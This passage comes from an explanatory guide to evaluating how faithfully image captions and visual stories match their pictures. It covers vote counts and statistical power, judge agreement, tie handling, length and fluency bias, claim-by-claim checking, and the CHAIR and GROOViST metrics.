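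An evaluator who distrusts the Bradley–Terry assumption can first test whether the images changed the comparisons. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of whether two sets of comparisons have the same win probabilities, with almost no assumptions about those probabilities. The test detected a difference between people's direct comparisons and comparisons derived from their numerical ratings, but no significant change in the relative performance of European football teams from one season to the next. It needs at least two comparisons of each pair of systems in each condition. It would also react to a change in noise, so a positive result needs further analysis before it can support a conclusion about grounding.

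### How many votes?

A study's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when there really is one. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a test at the 5% level, meaning one that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. To detect a change in win rate from p₁ to p₂, the number of votes needed in each condition is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

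where 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842, the two values that the 5% level and 80% power require. A free program by Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, does this kind of calculation. A move from 50% to 60% needs about 385 votes per condition. A move from 50% to 55% needs about 1,560, and one from 50% to 52% needs about 9,800, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of votes.

Image effects take many votes to detect because each is a difference between two uncertain win rates. About 780 votes in one condition are enough to show that a system wins 55% of the time rather than 50%. Showing that its win rate moved from 50% to 55% between conditions takes 1,560 votes in each, four times as many in total. The invented study, with 600 votes per condition, had a good chance of detecting changes of about eight percentage points or more.

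*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), a study of text summaries, reports that human evaluations usually use 50 to 100 texts. With 100 texts, the chance of detecting a small difference between two systems was about 20%, and with 500 it was about 50%. For machine translation, *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) calculates that detecting a one-point difference in quality takes at least 10,000 judgements, even from perfect annotators.

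A small study is also likely to exaggerate any change it detects. With 200 votes per condition, a real change of five points would be significant only about one time in six. The observed change would have to be almost ten points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction would be about twice the real change or more.

Comparing many systems requires even stronger evidence. Five systems form ten pairs, each with its own image effect, and one of the ten can easily pass a 5% test by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed the published accuracy of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions and corrected for all 36 comparisons between them. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. An evaluator is safer naming the one or two comparisons that matter before collecting any votes.

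### Several votes on one item

The sample sizes above assume that each vote is on a different item, since repeated votes on one item add less information. If a text describes snow that isn't in the image, five people may all vote against it, but their votes reflect the same mistake.

Survey statisticians call the resulting loss of information the design effect, an idea that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies to panels of model judges. With m votes per item and a correlation of ρ between votes on the same item, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of votes by it gives the number of independent votes they are worth. For two evenly matched systems, a ρ of 0.2 means that two judges of the same pair agree 60% of the time. This is how 1,500 votes would then count:

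| Items | Votes per item | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| 500 | 3 | 1,071 |
| 300 | 5 | 833 |
| 100 | 15 | 395 |

At this correlation, votes on one item give no more information than five independent votes would, however many people vote. Yet collecting several votes per item is standard practice. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed human evaluations at a large conference on language processing and found that 57% of the experiments collected three annotations per item.

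Steen and Markert (2021) found in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* that, for a fixed budget, collecting one judgement per summary ranks systems more reliably than collecting several. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion for translations in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They also recommend that one person judge all the systems' outputs for a given input, so that a lenient judge does not favour one system. More ratings per item can be better for some measures. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), they were better for two measures based on the size of errors, while more items were better when the measure was which model wins on each item.

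If a study has several votes per item, the evaluator can correct the error bars by resampling whole items with all their votes, as with the photo sequences in a ranking study. Suppose there are 100 items with five votes each, all five judges always agree, and each system wins half the items. Resampling single votes treats all 500 votes as independent and gives the win rate a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Resampling items gives 5 points, which is correct because only the 100 items are independent.

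The correction can be large or small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that it tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. In *What Proves You Wrong*, a benchmark of research proposals, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four models each write a proposal for each of 200 sets of papers, which gave 1,200 pairs of proposals. Resampling the sets instead of the pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11–27%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions.

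Votes from the same judge are also correlated, because a person who likes long sentences, for example, may repeatedly favor the same system. Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems in which the same three people judged everything, and standard tests gave a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This is a particular danger when measuring the effect of images if different people judge with and without them, as may have happened with KG-Story.

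Recruiting more judges and limiting how much each one does reduces the problem. The analysis can then use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the differences between systems along with the variation among judges and items. Steen and Markert's alternative is to give each group of judges its own block of items and average the votes within each block, so that the averages are independent. Accounting for variation among judges makes results look less certain. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), doing so raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset.

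### Do the judges agree?

Raw agreement is how often two judges of the same item give the same answer. Suppose three judges vote on five pairs of texts. They all choose A on the first three pairs, split two to one for A on the fourth, and split two to one for B on the fifth. All three possible pairings of judges agree on each of the first three pairs of texts, but only one pairing agrees on each of the last two. Raw agreement is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓)/5, or 73%.

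A received 12 of the 15 votes, and two judges who each chose A at random 80% of the time would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the greatest possible excess. The observed agreement here is 73.3%, so kappa is (0.733 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

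Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The observed disagreement here is 0.267. The expected disagreement is the probability that two different votes drawn at random from these 15 disagree, which is 2 × 12 × 3/(15 × 14) = 0.343, so alpha is 1 − 0.267/0.343 = 0.22. With many votes, alpha and kappa are nearly identical for data like these. Alpha also works when some judges skip items, and for rankings it can count a swap of neighbouring places as a smaller disagreement than a swap of first and last.

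Kappa and alpha depend heavily on how evenly the votes divide. If the judges had all chosen B on one of the three unanimous pairs, raw agreement would still be 73%, but kappa would be 0.44 and alpha 0.48. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), model judges comparing pairs of answers agreed 78% of the time, but kappa was only 0.39. With votes split evenly between two answers, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.56. If adding images makes the votes divide more evenly, kappa can rise even though the judges agree no more often, so an evaluator who compares kappa with and without images should also report raw agreement.

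Low agreement between annotators does not necessarily make the ranking of systems unreliable. When Steen and Markert's annotators ranked summaries by coherence, alpha was 0.43. But when the researchers split the data into halves that shared no annotators or documents, the systems' average ranks in the two halves had a correlation of 0.98, because individual quirks had largely averaged out.

Judges disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they differ over what matters in the image. One judge may mark down the fire hydrant caption for missing the rainbow, while another thinks the hydrant is the point of the picture. Cheng and colleagues had different annotators repeat 400 of their caption comparisons and found agreement of 0.782. They attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to differing views about which parts of an image to emphasise, not to mistakes. A simple check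 is to show some judges the same pair again a week later. Judges who repeat their choice but differ from everyone else probably have a different view, while those who change their answer were probably guessing or found the texts equally good.

### Ties

When two captions are equally good, forcing a judge to choose between them adds noise. Steen and Markert saw this when they asked people to rank summaries by how repetitive they were. Most summaries hardly repeated anything, annotators complained that the summaries were difficult to rank, and alpha fell to 0.18. The same would happen if judges had to rank several faithful captions by faithfulness.

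The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. A common way to handle them, described in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), is to give each side half a win. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers, counts each vote as two matches. The preferred chatbot wins both, or each chatbot wins one if they tie. This gives the same scores as half-wins, but treating the matches as separate votes doubles the apparent number of votes. The Davidson model instead adds a parameter for how often ties occur and makes them more likely between systems with similar scores.

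The choice of how to count ties can create or hide an image effect. Suppose that without images A gets 240 votes, B gets 160 and 200 are ties, and that with images A gets 300, B gets 200 and 100 are ties. If the analyst drops the ties, A wins 60% both times. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A rises from 57% to 58%. More importantly, the images helped judges choose between A and B, which neither win rate shows. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately for each condition avoids the problem.

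### What a ranking of systems hides

A system that wins 60% of its comparisons loses the other 40%, so its rank is a poor guide to any single text. Riley and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of professional translators ranked systems, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For translations from English into Chinese, the similarity was 0.85 over all the documents they shared but only 0.29 for a single document.

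Image effects can cancel out too. If the images raise A's win rate by 20 points on photographs of people and lower it by 20 points on photographs of street signs, the average effect is zero. Analyzing each kind of image separately would reveal this, but each kind then needs enough votes of its own.

Removing a few votes can often change the top places in a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes with the most influence on several leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first. Their method identifies the votes responsible, so an evaluator can read them and check whether they were decided by something important.

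For some uses, a rare failure matters more than average performance. A system might write the better radiology report in 98 of 100 comparisons and invent a tumour in the other two. Its win rate would be 98% and its Bradley–Terry score would be very high, but a hospital would still need to know that it sometimes invents tumours.

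## How fluency, length and detail sway judges who can see the image

Judges who can see the image may not check the text against it. Checking takes effort, while anyone can see at a glance which of two texts is longer or reads more smoothly. Their votes may therefore depend mainly on how the text is written.

### What the text alone can predict

One way to investigate this is to test how well a program predicts the votes without the image. Hsu and colleagues did this with VHED, their 2022 collection of 13,875 ranked story pairs. The five workers judging each pair split three to two about half the time. The team used the pairs to train Vrank, a program that predicts from the text alone how far apart workers will rank two stories. It picked the preferred story in 79.6% of the test pairs where at least four of the five workers agreed, and in 82.6% of the unanimous ones.

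That may be close to the best possible score. Five people are a small sample, so some four-to-one majorities are luck. A rough calculation that is not in the paper, based on how often the workers agreed, suggests that a program that always predicted what most workers prefer would match only about 86% of these majorities. If so, using the photographs could raise the score only slightly. Hsu and colleagues also added image features from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but Vrank's accuracy did not improve.

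The workers may still have taken the photographs into account. Vrank was trained on stories by a handful of systems, and a program can learn to recognise a system by its style. If workers ranked one system low because its stories did not fit the photographs, Vrank could learn to score that system's style low, and so predict the votes without measuring fit. Its accuracy fell to 58.8% on a different set of stories that had no pictures, so at least some of its skill was specific to the stories it was trained on. The CLIP result is also weak evidence that the workers ignored the photographs. CLIP features might capture that the pictures show a party but not that there is no baby at it, and about 11,000 training pairs are not many for learning that difference.

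Hsu and colleagues labelled 200 stories for errors, which gives some indication of how the workers used the photographs. Describing the wrong event had a correlation of −0.19 with the workers' rankings and −0.09 with Vrank's scores, so the workers may have used the photographs to notice that a story was about the wrong event. But mentioning objects missing from the photographs had a weaker correlation with the workers' rankings (−0.07) than with Vrank's scores (−0.16), even though Vrank had no access to the photographs. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so these differences are only suggestive.

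Some of the VHED votes may come from people who could not see the photographs, because one of its two KG-Story evaluations may be the ranking done without them. That evaluation would supply up to 5,000 pairs, roughly a third of VHED. If so, Vrank's success in predicting those votes is unsurprising and is not evidence of how people vote when they can see the photographs.

With votes from both conditions, researchers can run a cleaner test by training a text-only model on the votes cast without images and measuring how well it predicts the votes cast with them. If it predicts both sets equally well, the images probably changed few decisions.

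### Clumsy sentences and wrong objects

A small error analysis in the KG-Story paper is consistent with this. Hsu and colleagues drew stories at random until they had 50 with errors, then sorted them by the stage of the system that had failed. In 48%, the system had picked unsuitable words for the photographs, such as "museum", "band" and "music" for pictures of construction. In 26%, it had added a bad link from the knowledge graph, which in one case introduced a zebra. In the remaining 26%, the words were reasonable but the sentence was poor.

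The researchers examined 12 more stories that workers had ranked fourth or fifth out of five. The shares were 33%, 17% and 50%. Errors in recognising the images were less common than in the earlier stories, and bad sentences were about twice as common. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people give low ranks when they see simple, easily detected errors in the sentences.

This is plausible, but the 50% is only six of 12 stories. If the low-ranked stories had the same mix of errors as the rest, six or more bad sentences would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The recognition errors also include redundant words, so not all of them are failures of grounding.

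People can spot wrong content when asked to look for it. In *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models*, Tanti (2019) showed five annotators 200 photographs, each with one human caption and four from different neural networks. The annotators believed a computer had written all the captions. They ticked one box if they were satisfied with a caption's accuracy, even if the English was poor, and another if they were satisfied with its fluency, even if the caption was wrong.

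| Captions | Judged accurate | Judged fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87.1% | 65.7% |
| Four networks | 27.4–33.7% | 72.9–80.8% |

The human captions were much more accurate than the networks' captions but less fluent. All five annotators rejected the English of one human caption, "a cluttered computer desk has a nice chair with it". The networks relied on safe patterns like "a group of people sitting on a bench", and the network with the highest fluency score used the smallest vocabulary. Judges who chose by fluency alone would have preferred the networks' captions, although about 70% of those were inaccurate.

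Tanti did not ask which caption was better overall, so the study does not show how the annotators would have weighed accuracy against fluency. Many of the errors were also easy to notice, since the captions were short and often got the main subject wrong. The annotators agreed much less about fluency than about accuracy. They were unanimous about the accuracy of 63% of the human captions but about the fluency of only 20.5%, so even a separate fluency score can depend heavily on who gives it.

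### Confident wording

A false statement is harder to notice when the writer sounds sure of it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this on tasks without images: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions from specifications and answering how-to questions. They told language models to write either cautiously or with authority, and hid these instructions from the crowd workers who checked the answers for errors. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

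| Tone | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Source misstated: workers | Source misstated: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the workers found fewer. The last two columns are the most relevant to grounding because they count answers that misrepresent information in the request. When the request was to summarise an article, for example, the workers had the article on the screen, just as judges of a caption have the image. They still reported only a small fraction of the misstatements that the researchers found in confident answers.

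The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own counts are not fully independent. The study also does not show whether the effect is as strong with images. Comparing a caption with a photograph is often quicker than comparing a summary with an article, and a judge may see immediately that a tie confidently described as red is blue. Small objects and background details take longer to check, so confident wording seems more likely to sway judges about them.

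Hosking and colleagues also had workers rate some answers that belonged to a different request. Workers rated the mismatched answer below the other one more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. Many image studies use similar checks to remove careless judges. But workers who pass can still miss most factual errors, because a wrong detail is much harder to notice than a wrong subject.

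Workers also marked the mismatched answers as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. A low opinion of the whole answer apparently affected how they judged its parts. Judges in the wrong-image condition may likewise report clumsy writing that they would not have noticed otherwise.

### Length in public votes

Large public voting sites show how much length matters when people choose between descriptions of their own pictures. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, analysed 30,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between February and September 2024. Users uploaded an image, received answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for style:

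log-odds that i beats j = (s_i − s_j) + γ × (difference in style)

Here s is a model's strength, as before, and γ measures how much a feature such as length sways the vote. The researchers rescaled the differences so that features could be compared. For length, γ was 0.27 over all requests, 0.19 for homework problems and 0.46 for requests to describe an image. When two models are equally strong, a γ of 0.46 means the answer that is one unit longer on this scale wins about 61% of the time. For requests to describe an image, the number of named people, places and things had a much smaller effect, with a γ of 0.09.

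Chou and colleagues suspect that both models usually identify the main subject correctly, so voters decide on style. Users voted that both answers were bad in 11% of captioning comparisons, compared with 31% for homework. Adjusting for style also changed the captioning ranking considerably. InternVL2, which wrote unusually long answers, had ranked seventh for captioning and ninth overall, but dropped in most categories after the adjustment.

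Four doctoral students judged a sample of the same comparisons. Excluding ties, users agreed with the students 72% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 77% of the time. This suggests that the users' votes were not careless and that more educated judges would probably not change the results much. But the agreement does not show that either group checked the details, since people who share a taste for long answers will also agree.

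Newer models have replaced the ones in these votes, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the explanation about main subjects is right, style may matter even more now, because better models make fewer obvious mistakes that could decide a vote. The remaining mistakes tend to be where a hurried reader may miss them. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* divided long captions from six models into quarters and compared them with detailed human references. Weighted by the importance of the details, about 37% of the first quarter contradicted the reference, rising to about 47% in the middle half. The last quarter had much more filler, such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant". Someone who reads the opening closely and skims the rest will overrate the caption.

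### When the richer text deserves to win

Length and detail can also be real merits. The fire hydrant caption, for example, would be better with the rainbow in it. Someone who asks a model to describe a picture may want a full description. Chou and colleagues say training models to write long, well-formatted answers is "not necessarily bad". Hosking and colleagues found that workers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem, which suggests they wanted more content, not just more words.

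Suppose one description gives 20 details, 19 of them right, and another gives only four, all right. Someone searching a photo collection would probably be better off with the longer one, because it matches many more searches and only one of them wrongly. Likewise, the workers who judged stories for VHED had to choose the best story overall, so a worker who preferred a good plot with a doubtful detail to a dull list of true statements was doing the task properly.

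This defence is strongest when the eventual reader also sees the image, but often the reader doesn't. A judge who can see the picture loses little by forgiving a mistake in the text, because they can see what the picture shows. The same mistake could mislead a blind person who relies on the description, or a doctor who reads a report without looking at the scan. A judge's choice can therefore be reasonable for someone who has the image but a poor guide to which text would serve these readers.

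The defence also assumes that judges noticed the mistake and decided that the rest of the text made up for it. The results on confident wording suggest that they often did not notice it. An evaluator cannot tell which happened from a single vote, but can find out by pointing out the mistake afterwards and letting the judge change the vote. Judges who keep their vote still prefer the text knowing about the mistake. If many switch, the original votes overstated how much judges liked the text.

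### Separating the writing from the grounding

The simplest remedy is to compare texts of similar length. Evaluators can select matching pairs after the texts are written, or give every system the same word limit. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) used strict length limits to test how much useful content its captioning models could fit within them. Selecting pairs afterwards discards data and can distort the sample. If one system usually writes 300 words and another 100, the matched pairs will consist of the first system's unusually short texts and the second's unusually long ones. A word limit avoids this, but it tests how systems write under the limit rather than how they normally write. Under either method, the texts can still differ in tone and polish.

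Statistical adjustment, as in the VisionArena study, uses all the votes but treats length as irrelevant to quality. Mentioning a rainbow that is in the image makes a caption longer, so adjusting for length removes some of the credit for a true detail. Counting the things a caption names does not solve this, because an invented baby counts as much as a real one. The adjustment is also unreliable when each system's texts vary little in length, because it is then hard to separate the effect of length from the strength of the system.

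A better model enters true details, false details and words separately, if someone has checked the details against the images:

log-odds that i beats j = (s_i − s_j) + a × (extra true details) − b × (extra false details) + c × (extra words)

Suppose, with invented values, that each true detail adds 0.1 (a) to a text's score and each false one subtracts 0.4 (b). Four true details then make up for one false one. A picture archive might accept that trade-off, but a hospital would not. A small b does not show why judges were lenient, because it will be equally small whether they forgave the false details or missed them.

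Evaluators can also make the votes less ambiguous. When a judge prefers a text with five extra true details and one false one, the vote alone doesn't show what the judge thought of the false detail. Crowd workers for *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) compared pairs of answers, with instructions that distinguished merely less helpful answers from ones that conflicted with the image. This may have made them look harder for false details, but training still combined helpfulness and consistency with the image into one score.

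*RLHF-V* (2023), a method for training vision-language models to hallucinate less, has people correct the wrong segments of an answer instead of choosing between whole answers. The original and corrected answers therefore differ mainly in the error. When the researchers replaced the corrections with 2,200 whole-answer preferences about hallucination, the model learned less efficiently. They attribute the corrections' advantage to less ambiguous labels and less irrelevant variation in wording. The result is about training, but the same ambiguity makes whole-answer preferences harder to interpret in an evaluation.

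### Pairs that differ in one detail

Two texts that differ in only one visual detail have almost the same length, tone and fluency. Hodosh and Hockenmaier used closely controlled pairs in 2016 to test captioning systems. *Room for improvement in automatic image description* (2017) explains that a system had to choose between an image's original description and an altered one, and that the researchers could look for particular weaknesses by choosing what to alter. Tanti gives the example of "a man at a podium" and "a woman at a podium", and reports that a model's accuracy was close to chance when the wrong caption still named the right scene. Tanti also describes a later test that replaced single words in captions. This test was hard for many models but trivial for people.

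Evaluators can test their judges with such pairs. A judge who picks the true version either used the image or guessed which version was more likely. To rule out guessing, evaluators should show some judges the pairs without the image, and should make the less likely version true about half the time. If every banana in the study were yellow, for example, judges could get every pair about banana color right without the image.

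Judges comparing two nearly identical texts know exactly where to look, which limits what their scores show. A judge who easily notices when one of these texts gets the sex of a person at a podium wrong may miss the same mistake in the ninth sentence of a long description. A high score shows that judges can see a detail when they look for it, but not that they would check it in an ordinary comparison.

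A harder version of the test measures how much a false detail lowers the win rate of a long, polished text. The evaluator pairs that text with a short, plain one, both of them true. Some judges, chosen at random, compare the two as they are, and the others compare them after the evaluator has changed one detail in the long text to make it false. The writing is practically the same in both groups, so any fall in the long text's win rate is due to the false detail. A fall from 70% to 66% would mean the false detail had little effect. Detecting a fall of that size with 80% power would take about 2,100 votes in each group, though a serious error ought to produce a larger fall, which would take fewer votes to detect.

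This tests the judges on errors that the evaluator has planted, and real errors may be easier or harder to notice. It is therefore worth looking separately at the real pairs in which the better-written text is the less faithful one. In other pairs, a judge who goes by the writing and a judge who checks the image will make the same choice. Here is an invented example:

| Better-written text is | Pairs | Judges chose the more faithful text |
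|---|---|---|
| also more faithful | 800 | 760 (95%) |
| less faithful | 200 | 90 (45%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 850 (85%) |

Judges who can see the image score 85% overall, but a judge who considered only the writing would score 80%. When the better-written text is less faithful to the image, these judges choose the more faithful text less than half the time.

To find the conflicting pairs, the evaluator must measure each quality separately. Votes cast without the image can show which text reads better, but someone has to check the statements against the image to measure faithfulness. Mistakes in either measure can distort the result disproportionately because the conflicting pairs are a minority. If the evaluator sorts 10% of the pairs in the example into the wrong group, 80 ordinary pairs join the conflicting group and 20 conflicting pairs leave it. Ordinary pairs then make up nearly a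 third of the conflicting group, and the judges appear to choose the more faithful text 60% of the time instead of 45%.

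## Checking each statement against the image

A ranking can show that judges prefer one text to another, but not which sentence is false. To find that out, someone has to split the text into single claims and compare each one with the image. This takes longer than ranking, but it identifies which words are wrong, so a developer knows what to fix and a reader can check the judgement.

In an invented example, the first of four photographs shows a girl and a dog on a beach. In the second, the dog comes out of the sea with a stick in its mouth. In the third, the girl and an older woman share chips on a bench, and in the fourth, all three walk towards a car. A model writes: "Mia took a dog to the beach. The dog ran out of the sea with a ball. Mia's grandmother had packed sandwiches. They were happy as they walked to the car."

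| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A girl was on a beach with a dog | Supported | First photograph |
| The girl's name is Mia | Permitted invention | A name |
| The dog came out of the sea | Supported | Second photograph |
| The dog had a ball | Contradicted | It had a stick |
| The woman is Mia's grandmother | Permitted invention | A family tie |
| The woman had packed sandwiches | Not visible | They eat chips, but there may be sandwiches in a bag |
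| They were happy | Permitted invention | A feeling |
| They walked to the car | Supported | Fourth photograph |

The rules here let a story add names, family ties and feelings. With those three claims excluded, the photographs support three of the remaining five, or 60%. If the text were a caption, the same additions would count as "not visible", and the share would be three of eight, or 38%. The evaluator therefore has to set the rules before labelling starts and report which claims the percentage includes.

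The other number to report is coverage, the share of the important image content that the text mentions. The evaluator lists that content before reading any of the texts. Here the list might be the girl, the dog, the beach, the dog coming out of the sea, the stick, the older woman, the shared chips and the walk to the car. The story mentions six of these eight things, so its coverage is 75%.

The story loses credit twice for the ball, once for making a false claim and once for leaving out the stick. Kasai and colleagues avoid this by correcting such a mistake before they score coverage, which would raise the story's coverage score to seven out of eight. They don't correct pure inventions, because nothing in the image corresponds to them.

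Suppose another model writes: "Some people went out. They had an animal with them. They did something together. It was a nice day." The last sentence is an opinion, which the rules allow, and the photographs support the other three, so this story scores 100%. But it names none of the eight things on the list. Even if "people" counts as mentioning the girl and the woman, and "animal" as mentioning the dog, its coverage is only 38%.

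Evaluators differ over whether such broad terms should count. The annotation protocol in *VCap* (2026) counts content as covered if the caption uses a synonym or a broader term, but Kasai and colleagues take points off a caption that calls an otter "a small animal". Their rule exposes vague text better.

### How to split and label

The way a text is split into claims can change its score. If the model had written "a blue ball", one annotator might record one false claim and another two, one for the ball and one for its colour. The share of supported claims in the same story would then be 60% or 50%. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) instructs its splitting model to use as few claims as possible and never to repeat a fact in a more specific form. *VisExMEM* (2026) keeps each attribute with the thing it describes, and gives the splitting model only the caption so that the image cannot influence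 the split. Annotators for that study also judge the quality of the split.

Evaluators also need a rule for hedged claims. The instructions in *IntroConformal* (2026) turn these into direct claims, so "possibly a wolf" becomes "a wolf". This makes the claim easier to check, but a model that hedges then gets the same mark as one that states the claim more confidently than it should. Evaluators can record the hedge separately if that difference matters to them.

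It is hardest to distinguish claims that the image contradicts from claims that it can neither confirm nor refute. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. The rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* count "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere in the tropics, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

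Checkers can be unsure about more claims than they reject, so the share of supported claims depends on how the evaluator treats uncertain answers. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) asked volunteers to check claims from three sets of machine captions and answer "yes", "uncertain" or "no". For the study's own captions, they answered "yes" to 78.4% of 111 claims, "uncertain" to 19.8% and "no" to none. For captions by LLaVA-NeXT, the figures were 70.2%, 21.3% and 4.3% of 47 claims. If the evaluator counts uncertain claims as unsupported, about 78% and 70% of the claims are supported. If the evaluator drops them, the shares rise to 100% and 94%.

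Human-written stories give a standard for how much invention to expect. *Visual Writing Prompts* (2023) labels the events in human stories, and the people and things involved in them, as visible in the image, inferable from it or neither. In a sample from VIST, the most widely used visual storytelling dataset, 45% of events were visible, 46% were inferable and 8% were neither. For people and things, the shares were 54%, 33% and 14%. The sample had only 84 events, but that is enough to show that a storytelling model doesn't need a perfect grounding score to match people.

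### Do accurate texts leave more out?

*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), a study of video captions, did not find that models that left more out made fewer factual errors. Across six models, the correlation between how often they left things out and how often they made factual errors was −0.02 with one way of detecting omissions and +0.71 with another. A trade-off would have made it clearly negative. Similarly, in the Kasai study, human captions beat the best system's captions on both precision (4.82 to 4.54) and recall (4.35 to 3.97).

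The video study also describes how an evaluator who looks only at rejected captions can find a false trade-off between omissions and errors. The two had a correlation of −0.52 among stretches of video whose captions had been rejected, but −0.01 across all 4,672 stretches. This happens because a caption is rejected only if it has at least one fault, so a rejected caption with no omission must have some other fault.

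### Counting objects with CHAIR

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early automatic check of this kind. It looks for objects that a caption names but the image lacks. A program finds the object words in the caption and uses a list of synonyms to match them to 80 types of object, so that "player" becomes "person". It then checks whether each object appears in the image's object labels or in captions that people wrote for the image. Both the labels and the human captions are necessary, because people leave objects out of captions and the labels miss some things that people call a "table".

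CHAIR gives two scores: the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. The caption about a woman on a cell phone mentions three objects, but the bench is absent, so its first score is 0.33. Across the models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested on a standard set of images, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an absent object. Training one model to score higher on CIDEr, which measures resemblance to human captions, raised its share of such captions from 8.4% to 13.6%.

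The list of 80 types doesn't include snow, so CHAIR would miss the snow on GLAC's Christmas tree. It also doesn't check colours, actions or anything the caption leaves out. Researchers still use it. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, applies it to much longer descriptions. Caption-level scores are hard to compare when the captions differ in length. If 5% of mentioned objects are absent from the image and mistakes are independent, about 14% of captions with three objects and 40% of captions with ten will contain a mistake.

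### Matching phrases to regions with GROOViST

Unlike CHAIR, GROOViST, the grounding measure that Surikuchi and colleagues built in 2023, does not need a fixed list of objects or any labels for the images. It works as follows:

1. A program extracts the noun phrases from the story, such as "the dog" or "silly faces".
2. CLIP, the model that matches images with text, compares each phrase with regions of all the photographs. The phrase keeps its highest similarity score.
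3. The program compares this score with a threshold, which is the average score of all noun phrases in the dataset. A phrase at or above the threshold keeps its score. A phrase below it gets a negative score equal to the shortfall.
4. The program multiplies each result by a concreteness rating, which people have given to about 40,000 English words. "Dog" therefore counts for more than "time".
5. It adds up the results and divides by the number of phrases.

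Suppose the threshold is 0.22. If "the dog" has a similarity of 0.27 and a concreteness of 5, it contributes 0.27 × 5 = 1.35. If "a ball" has a similarity of 0.18 and the same concreteness, it contributes −(0.22 − 0.18) × 5 = −0.20. The average is about 0.58. With these invented numbers, the dog adds more than six times what the ball subtracts, so a story can include several objects that aren't in the images and still get a positive score.

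The threshold is an average, so some phrases will usually fall below it even if every story in the dataset is true. Surikuchi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the measure sensitive to the dataset. They also note that the measure ignores verbs. "The dog chased the boy" and "the boy chased the dog" contain the same noun phrases, so they get the same score.

GROOViST's scores agree moderately with human ratings. On 3,391 image captions that three experts had rated identically, the rank correlation was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to compare a whole caption with a whole image, had a higher correlation of 0.56. But GROOViST is designed for stories, where a sentence may mention a circus that only appears two photographs later. CLIPScore compares each sentence only with its own photograph, while GROOViST searches all of them. When five people rated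 the grounding of 100 stories, GROOViST's scores matched their ratings better than CLIPScore's did on stories with many such mismatches, but CLIPScore's matched better on the rest.

A version of GROOViST without the penalty or the concreteness ratings agreed better with the caption ratings, at 0.46. But it hardly distinguished real stories from random ones, as the gap between their scores fell from 0.413 to 0.025. Agreement with caption ratings is therefore not enough to choose a measure for stories.

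### Closeness to human stories

A GROOViST score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what a good story would get. In their 2024 study, Surikuchi and colleagues use the human story for the same photographs as the standard. They score both stories on coherence (C), grounding (G) and lack of repetition (R), then average the differences:

distance = (|C_human − C_model| + |G_human − G_model| + |R_human − R_model|) / 3

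G is the GROOViST score. For C, a language model estimates how likely each sentence is to follow the ones before it. R falls as the story repeats more words. The vertical bars mean only the size of each difference counts, so a story loses points for being either more or less grounded than the human one.

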